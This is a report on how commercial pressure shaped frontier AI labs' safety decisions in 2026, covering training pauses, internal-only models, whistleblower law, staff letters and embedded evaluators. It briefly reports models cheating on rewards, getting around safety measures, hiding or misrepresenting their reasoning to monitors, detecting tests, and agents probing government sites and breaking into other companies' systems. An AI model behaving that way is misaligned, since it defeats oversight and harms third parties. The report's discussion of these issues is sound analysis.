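OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, but it can teach the model to cheat. OpenAI used the time to strengthen the closed environments where it trains models and to extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it experimented on a smaller scale.

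OpenAI wrote that the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." It estimated that monitoring a model took about 20% as much computing power as running it. If a lab with a fixed number of chips monitored everything, it would have about 17% less computing power for running its models.

During the pause, OpenAI slowed some of its most dangerous training but kept working on much else. According to Fortune (2026), its researchers were each running more experiments in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025.

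OpenAI also released Astra within five weeks of announcing the delay, after adding safeguards. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that by 11 September so many people were using the model that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A company with too few chips to serve its customers loses less by launching a few weeks late than one with chips to spare.

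Politicians were pressing OpenAI as well. The day before it announced the delay, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester had written to OpenAI and Anthropic to demand more information about their security (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Other lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). OpenAI may have hoped that a voluntary pause would make a compulsory one less likely. But its own evidence about Astra would have been reason enough to delay, and its framework required strong safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

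One of the August changes could outlast the pause. Fortune (2026) reports that the new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must pause the run. Someone with a deadline will be tempted to let a doubtful run continue until morning. Making a pause the default reduces that temptation and protects junior employees, who would otherwise have to justify an expensive interruption.

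The next pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the public learned of the pause on 25 September, within hours of OpenAI's disclosure that some of its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites.

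OpenAI says it paused five days before the disclosure, which suggests that the danger itself was the main reason. A pause after the disclosure might have been an attempt to limit the bad publicity. Outsiders can't confirm the date OpenAI gives.

OpenAI also had selfish reasons to be careful. Earlier in September, Altman had said that putting more emphasis on safety would have drawbacks but was worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026)). OpenAI was trying to raise tens of billions of dollars, and investors would probably have minded another serious accident more than an 11-day delay.

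On 28 September, while training was still on hold, OpenAI proposed requiring labs to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets the goal of a full safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind that airlines and nuclear power stations use. OpenAI resumed training three days later, presumably with something less than a full safety case.

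Some of the restrictions continued after the September pause. OpenAI announced in October that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). By November it could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position. Altman and Greg Brockman have since called for shared safety standards, partly so that careful companies don't fall behind.

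### Models that stay inside the lab

The debate has since shifted from when to release the strongest models to whether to release them at all. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the discussions and reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

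The two main technical worries in the sources concern what happens as models improve. One is that models get better at winning rewards by cheating, which can include getting around safety measures. The other is that they do more reasoning without writing it down, or write a misleading version for the people checking it, so researchers can no longer rely on reading a model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour.

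Some employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage, and cited its pretraining delay.

Mills doesn't say how many employees "many" means, and worried people are more likely to talk to a journalist. But these employees have better information than almost anyone else. Parekh notes that one research run at Anthropic used 31 million tokens in 36 hours, about ten times what someone could get from a $200-a-month subscription in that time. The employees have seen what the models do with far more computing power than the public can afford, which could also lead them to overestimate the danger of a public version with tighter limits.

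Keeping a model internal prevents some harm, because criminals can't subscribe to it and the lab can monitor every use. The lab loses sales, but it still has an incentive to hurry because it can use the model to build the next one.

Suppose an unreleased model lets researchers do in two months what used to take three. If the lab keeps it internal for six months, its researchers do nine months' worth of work, while a rival without such a model does six. The lab has given up revenue and gained three months on the rival. Executives who care most about staying ahead might accept that trade, and staff who hold shares might agree, if investors expect the lead to be profitable later.

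The 50% increase in speed is invented, but internal models are already very useful for research. Mills reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been seeking for more than 150 years. According to Fortune, OpenAI said that several of its teams had stopped holding office hours to help researchers with technical problems because AI agents now handled much of that work. People are still needed, at least for longer tasks. Among tasks lasting four to eight hours that agents completed successfully, more than half required human help at least once.

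Internal models can also be dangerous, and several of the incidents in 2026 involved models that no lab had released. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Secrecy can make faults harder to notice. ChatGPT's users spotted its flattery within days, but only staff and the few outside evaluators with access would see a similar fault in an internal model.

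A lab with large bills may not be able to withhold its best model for long. Some people Mills interviewed suggested that labs could keep the model inside the company and sell products that use it, for example in science or mathematics. This would restore some of the lost revenue, but also some of the pressure to launch on time.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Pressure to hurry | What the lab did | Other possible reasons |
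|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022 | A chance to be first | Waited until March 2023 | Small company with money in the bank |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Fixed launch date, a day before Google's conference | Ran catastrophic-risk tests in one week | First use of a new process |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Competition with OpenAI | Published the model card three weeks late | "Experimental" release |
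| OpenAI's testing, April 2025 | Rivals' frequent launches | Gave some testers only days | Automated tests, similar models |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Rivals might release dangerous models first | Allowed itself to relax some safeguards if they did | One more model may add little harm |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Users liked it | Launched despite testers' doubts, then withdrew it | No test for flattery |
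| Anthropic's scaling policy, February 2026 | Rivals might not pause | Dropped its promise to pause alone | The promise may have been unworkable |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Demand for the strongest model | Limited it to about 50 organisations | Scarce chips, high price |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Customers waiting for Astra | Paused some training for two weeks and delayed Astra | Pressure from lawmakers, scarce chips |
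| OpenAI, September 2026 | Rivals kept training | Paused its most capable models for 11 days | Fear of another public incident |
| Anthropic's next model, 2026 | Race for the frontier | Delayed pretraining by six weeks | Time to improve security |

Commercial pressure seems to have affected the timing and thoroughness of safety work more than the choice to build and sell a model. When a rival or a launch date was close, labs shortened tests, published reports late or loosened their own rules. When labs held back a model, they usually did so after an accident or because they had strong evidence of a specific danger, such as cyberattacks. The first Claude is the clearest exception, and Anthropic's six-week delay may be another. Most recent delays lasted a few weeks, and no lab gave up a model for good in any of these cases.

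Rushing a release did not always cause harm. For example, there is no public evidence that the short tests of GPT-4o missed a catastrophic danger. A lab that is short of chips or afraid of new laws may benefit from delaying a release, so waiting did not always require much sacrifice.

About half of the rows in the table show a lab being careless, but that share depends on which decisions became public, so it isn't a good estimate of how often labs are careless. Leaks are mostly about bad decisions, because a tester who had plenty of time has little reason to call a journalist. Companies would rather publicise a pause than a skipped test, so their own statements are mostly about good decisions. Nobody outside the labs knows how many launches were quietly delayed by a month because a safety team asked for more time, or how many went ahead after a manager refused such a request. The release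 dates are the most reliable part of the table, because anyone could see when a model or a report came out. The reasons are less reliable, because most come from companies defending their decisions or from staff who disagreed with them.

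## What can a researcher who objects do, and what has it changed?

A researcher who thinks a lab is doing something dangerous can complain to a manager, refuse the work, go to a regulator, speak publicly or resign. One acting alone rarely stops a launch and may lose a lot of money.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed violated it, according to a Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. People who refused to sign could lose equity that had already vested. Gizmodo reported that some had only a week to decide.

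Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left OpenAI in 2024, risking nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After Vox exposed the terms that May, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Vox then obtained documents that Altman had reportedly signed, which included the threat to take back equity. His signature makes his explanation less convincing, though executives do sign papers they haven't read closely.

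OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from their promises. One stubborn employee and a journalist won this change quickly, and the company gave up very little by making it. Keeping the terms once they were public would have made it harder to recruit.

The threat could have silenced people even though OpenAI never carried it out. Someone with $2 million at stake who saw a 10% chance of losing it would face an expected loss of $200,000 by refusing to sign. Nobody knows how many people signed and kept quiet, because the agreement also stopped them from mentioning it.

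In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They asked AI companies to stop punishing criticism about risk, support open discussion of it, and set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about a danger after every other route had failed.

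Only five of the 13 still worked at one of the two companies. The four at OpenAI signed anonymously, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name.

### What the law protects

The 13 wanted new protections because most American whistleblower laws cover people who report violations of the law. Training a model that might escape its developers' control may not break any law.

California partly closed this gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Under its whistleblower section, reproduced by FindLaw, a lab may not use a contract to stop certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for reporting it. They can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

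SB 53 defines "catastrophic" risk narrowly. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of damage. It must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a model that evades control, or a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision. An engineer who expected a model to do $300 million of damage would not be reporting a catastrophic risk, though few people could estimate the damage that precisely in advance.

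Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents can use this protection. LawAI thinks that could mean a few people on a safety team or a large share of the staff, and a court may have to decide. Contractors have no protection, although labs often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill late in the process, according to an official California Assembly analysis. *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*, from the San Francisco Public Press, harshly criticises the resulting law.

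The law is stronger when a company breaks its own safety commitments. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and any employee may report a breach to the authorities. For example, a tester at OpenAI who saw the company skip a test required by its published framework could go to the attorney general without having to prove that anyone might die. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because fewer specific commitments leave employees with fewer breaches to report.

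SB 53 also helps employees prove retaliation. Once a safety employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The fine for retaliation is only $10,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue earns in under 11 minutes, but a lawsuit could cost the company far more.

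SB 53's easier standard of proof is of limited help, and might not have helped a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026. Sayidali and colleagues write that the company fired her within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections played no part in the firing. She denied the discrimination. Her concerns were serious, but they probably did not meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk.

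The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, and this protection was scheduled to start in August 2026. The directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. It can also protect people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. Whistleblowers must be reporting a breach of the law, but the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a grave danger could itself be a breach. Lawmakers wrote the directive for people working in Europe, and it may do little for someone in San Francisco.

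One of several proposals before the US Congress is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which three Republican and three Democratic senators sponsored in May 2025, according to MeriTalk. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. According to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back and twice the lost pay. At a frontier lab, it would matter even more whether a court also restored the worker's unvested shares.

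The bill was still in committee in June 2026, although 22 groups had urged the committee's chairman to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. That month two of its sponsors proposed adding nearly identical rules, which would also cover contractors, to the annual defence bill. Congress almost always passes that bill. A broader draft law on AI also contains whistleblower protections. In October three members of the House introduced a bill to protect people who report wrongdoing at any company overseen by the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026).

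Labs can also offer protection voluntarily. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic has since taken similar steps, and OpenAI then updated its policy, according to The Information. When the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group in Berlin, asked companies to publish their policies, one replied with a cease-and-desist letter.

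The Information also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic did support SB 53. Companies can accept a published policy more easily than a law because they can change the policy later.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

These rules would have been little help to Jacob Coxon, who announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He had done pretraining research for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that neither company was acting responsibly.

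Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

He had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees there must stay for six before any shares vest. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he therefore had nothing more to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI, so in theory he could profit if his post damaged its main rival. But he had attacked OpenAI too, and a general slowdown would probably lower the value of his remaining shares.

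Coxon also told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He thought fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify pushing ahead. Models were also becoming harder to monitor, because they often recognised when someone was testing them.

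His accusation was therefore mainly a prediction about incentives. In four months in pretraining, he would not have seen everything that happened in safety testing, so the fact that he saw no compromises is only weak evidence that there were none. But admitting this makes him more believable, since someone who only wanted to hurt Anthropic would be unlikely to volunteer it.

Several colleagues supported Coxon in public and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger agreed that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried, and that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's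 account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

Hubinger and Marks mostly confirmed that the danger was real and unsolved, which is close to what Anthropic later told its investors. They could say this without believing that the company was behaving irresponsibly, and both could think they would do more good by staying.

Critics complained that Coxon offered no evidence. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, pointed out that Coxon named no dangerous project, published no emails and proposed no law. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and feared that a frightened public would get bad policy. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said that Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle, because he had revealed nothing private about either company.

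Krietzberg was right about that, but publishing the evidence the critics wanted would have been risky. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, but Coxon would have been posting confidential emails publicly. It is also unclear what he could have posted, since he had seen no corners cut. Forlini conceded that Coxon's vagueness might make it easier for others to speak, since they would not feel they had to prove everything first.

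Within two days the post had more than 150 million views. Jan Leike's similar message on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg suggests that many Americans were already angry about AI because of data centres being built near their homes, and that people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it. That would explain how the warning spread, whether or not it is true.

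Politicians reacted quickly, and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell." An effect on Anthropic is much harder to find. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the company had already said it was taking steps to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension." Labs were also already pausing some work after their models had broken into other companies' systems.

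Coxon directed his main request to other researchers, asking whether they should keep their heads down because AI was "happening anyway" or use the moment to demand different conditions. Six weeks before he resigned, he had joined more than a thousand other employees in signing an open letter.

### The staff revolt of November 2023

The most powerful collective action by lab staff so far supported a chief executive. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and said he had not been consistently candid with it. Within three days about nine in ten employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought him back. He returned within the week. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to remove him, lost their seats.

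Money was an obvious motive for signing. The planned share sale valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year, and Microsoft's job offer could not replace the sale. One employee told Business Insider that long-serving staff with a lot of equity had drafted the letter and phoned colleagues late on Sunday night to urge them to sign.

But the sale can't explain every signature. In January 2023, Altman said the company had 375 employees. If more than 700 people signed in November, at least 325 had joined that year, and most of those probably had few or no vested shares to sell. They might still have wanted to protect their jobs and the shares they expected to receive later.

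Many employees liked Altman, and the board gave them little reason to change their minds, since it made a serious accusation and explained almost nothing. The signatories also wrote that the board had undermined OpenAI's mission, and they could have meant it. If the company fell apart, its researchers would scatter to Microsoft and other rivals, which a believer in "better us than them" would see as a disaster for safety too.

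Nearly everyone at OpenAI had reasons of loyalty, mission and money to sign the letter, so it's hard to tell from a signature which mattered most. Money and fear that the company would collapse probably explain why almost all the staff signed. Loyalty better explains why they demanded Altman's return, since a new chief executive and a calmer board might also have saved the share sale.

Powerful employees do not necessarily make a lab more cautious. The revolt removed two directors who had tried to use the board's power over the company. Whether or not they used it wisely, later directors will remember that the staff can defeat them.

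A smaller group later had some success by appealing to officials who could overrule OpenAI. In April 2025, former employees and others asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Fortune reported that they argued it would betray the duty owed to the nonprofit's beneficiaries. The former employees could no longer threaten to quit, but the attorneys general could block the deal. In May, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Other critics had also objected, so the former employees deserve only part of the credit.

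### The open letters of 2026

Early in 2026 the US defence department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided," urging their employers to hold the same limits, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

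The signatories wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand." They were trying to help engineers who won't refuse alone. A public list lets each employee see how many others agree, and lets each company see that its rival's staff may resist.

The letter did not stop OpenAI from reaching its own agreement with the department. OpenAI soon added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans, after criticism from inside and outside the company, and the letter may have contributed to that change.

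Google's employees had won more in 2018, when thousands of them protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the military. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it dropped that pledge in February 2025. A company can give in to its staff and later reverse the decision, once the people who cared most have left or the business has become more valuable.

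"Pacing the Frontier," the letter Coxon signed, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technical tools and forms of governance "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They wrote that competition prevented any company or country from slowing down alone.

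The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a neutral party to check that every company did so (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

A copy of the list saved on the first day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a slightly later count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn:

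| Company | Signatures in the saved list | Signatures that evening | Staff on LinkedIn | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | not counted | not counted | not counted |

LinkedIn profiles give only a rough estimate of a company's size. The figure for Google DeepMind is probably too high, because its signatories include people from other parts of Google. Across the three companies, about 4% of staff had signed, compared with about 90% of OpenAI's staff in November 2023. The total later reached 1,324, according to the software developer Willison. Mowshowitz noticed that almost nobody from xAI had signed.

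The list was much stronger in senior names. Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer and Meta's chief scientist. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language.

This makes the letter good evidence that senior people at rival labs agree about the danger, but it does little to show that staff can force a company to act against its wishes. Even so, nearly a quarter of the first-day signatories hid their names. They may have signed before their employers endorsed the letter, worried about later managers, or wanted privacy.

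Nate Soares thought the letter was too soft. It began by calling a better future with AI "not guaranteed." He replied that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz agreed that the danger was greater than the letter suggested, but thought stronger wording would have lost it important signatures.

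Some signatories went further in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear reaction and wanted a coordinated slowdown. Geoff Penington, also at OpenAI, said he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but now half wished they were harder.

### Influence over OpenAI's politics

OpenAI's researchers seem to have changed the company's politics more than its models. Curi reported on 2 October that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had cancelled plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also told her they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company had recently supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California.

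Some people in Washington thought the researchers had become too powerful. A source close to the administration said the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it was no longer a leader on policy. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner.

Executives also had their own reasons to change course. People close to the companies told Curi that a political backlash and a series of safety incidents had made some regulation look inevitable, so the companies had begun trying to shape the rules in their favour. OpenAI said that its policy positions depended mainly on how fast its technology was advancing. Researchers who had pushed for new rules would be inclined to think they had persuaded their bosses, who would be reluctant to admit that staff pressure had influenced them.

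The cancelled donation is the best evidence of staff influence, because the researchers had criticised that particular group and Brockman then decided not to give it more money. The support for regulation is harder to attribute to staff, because it came after OpenAI's models had attacked another company, and OpenAI might have wanted to look cooperative even if its employees had said nothing.

On 1 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. All three had recently posted about AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Wang had also signed "Pacing the Frontier" under her own name.

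The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had accused three safety researchers it fired of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI later said that an investigation had found breaches of its rules (KSL, *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy*).

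Outsiders can't judge whether the accusation was fair. A lab targeted by foreign spies has to enforce its rules on secrets, and more than 300 OpenAI employees had signed the July letter without any known punishment. But staff can't see the evidence either, and may conclude that it is safer to avoid outside safety groups altogether. If the three did share the material, SB 53 probably would not have protected them, because its list of recipients doesn't include private organisations.

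### When staff have leverage

Who signs matters more than how many sign. A lab can replace most of its employees within months, but very few people can lead a large training run, and their high pay reflects how much labs want to keep them. If 50 of them threatened to leave together, they could delay a model for longer than a thousand other employees could.

Their threat to leave also has to be believable. OpenAI's staff had an offer from Microsoft in 2023, and the board could see that nearly all of them were ready to accept it. A researcher who objects to building dangerous AI has a harder choice, because the most attractive offers come from other frontier labs. Moving to one hurts the old employer without slowing the race, and leaving the industry means giving up the work as well as the money.

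When researchers make a threat together and in public, it is more believable and they are better protected. A company can fire three researchers, but firing 300 would damage it more than meeting most of their demands. Anonymous signatures help less because the other signatories can't tell whether the unnamed people would act.

Whether staff succeed may depend most on what they ask for. OpenAI could drop its exit agreements with little sacrifice, and Brockman could cancel a donation without delaying any model. Supporting a law is a bigger concession for a lab, but the law also binds its rivals, so the lab need not fall behind. A company that paused alone for a long time could lose billions of dollars and perhaps its place at the frontier. Staff have had their clearest successes with demands that were easy to grant, although companies may also have granted harder ones that nobody outside heard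 about.

By late November, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted their companies to stop training new models entirely. As far as is publicly known, no large group of researchers at any frontier lab has refused to work until that happens.

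## Can ownership rules, outside checks or agreements change the incentives?

An employee who refuses to work on a dangerous model can lose a great deal, and the lab may launch it anyway. A lab or a government can instead try to change what people gain or lose by releasing a model early. Labs have tried boards with a duty to the mission, outside evaluators and stricter internal reviews, and their leaders have lately asked for rules that would also bind their rivals. Many of these measures barely change those gains and losses.

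### Mission structures under pressure

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

A lab that expects to help the leader gains nothing by cutting tests to overtake it. But OpenAI, whose charter promises such help, decides for itself whether a rival is safe enough and close enough to building AGI, and it has never publicly said that one was. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) extrapolates that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away at Anthropic. Anthropic has at least as good a claim to care about safety as any other large lab, so if he is right, the charter's conditions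 may already hold. Yet OpenAI has not offered to stop competing. It could reply that AGI is further off or that Anthropic doesn't share its values, and nobody could prove it wrong.

The case for OpenAI's profit caps was stronger. When OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. Suppose that rushing a model gave those investors a 1% chance of making 1,000 times their money. That chance would be worth ten times their investment on average without a cap, but only one times their investment with it. A cap like this hardly discourages rushing for ordinary profits, but it removes most of the reward for gambling on the enormous profits that AGI might bring.

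OpenAI dropped its profit caps in its 2025 restructuring. Altman said that May that the caps made sense when one lab seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. OpenAI gave competition as its reason for removing a rule that would have weakened the incentive to compete. The attorneys general attached conditions that protect directors who put safety before profit, but these don't change the value of anyone's shares.

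The trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board own no shares, so they would lose no money if the company held back a model. They chose Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, as a director in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, in 2025, without any visible dispute. There is no public record of them overruling management or objecting when the company dropped its promise to pause.

This could mean that executives avoid proposals the trustees would reject, in which case the Trust works without using its power. It could also mean that the trustees hesitate to confront people who know far more about the technology. OpenAI's directors confronted their chief executive in November 2023, and three of the four who had voted to dismiss him left the board when he returned. Now that Anthropic is publicly listed, outsiders should at least hear about an open conflict there sooner, because US rules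 require listed companies to report a director's departure within four business days.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators can make it harder for a lab to hide a rushed test. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners who work inside large banks (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove certain categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

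OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Altman promised "employee-like access" on 12 September, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups on 16 November. Two of them, Transluce and Apollo Research, have published their terms in detail:

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk teams | A few models and selected tests, for six weeks | Selected models, records and pre-approved staff, for four months |
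| What the lab can keep out of the report | Information in preset categories | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Confidential information, and staff remarks that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't verify |

OpenAI can also ask the assessors to delay publication. Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

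The dispute grew in December, when Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had reduced the assignment to "one part of one model's training," according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

Of the other two groups, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme overall because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge.

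The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because many employees worry most about those models. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. An executive who expects the committee to read a bad result has a reason to fix the problem first, even if the public never hears of it.

METR has used such access to assess Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR's longer *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR estimated that capabilities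 were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration.

The terms of that study let Anthropic remove any non-public information. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. As a result, readers cannot check the reasons for METR's concerns.

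Outside evaluators can sometimes publish their findings without heavy redaction. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a study of whether AI agents might act against their developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, with a few exceptions noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. But the best evidence that a lab is automating its research may also show rivals how to do it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes such arguments and reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although their leaders had promised editorial independence.

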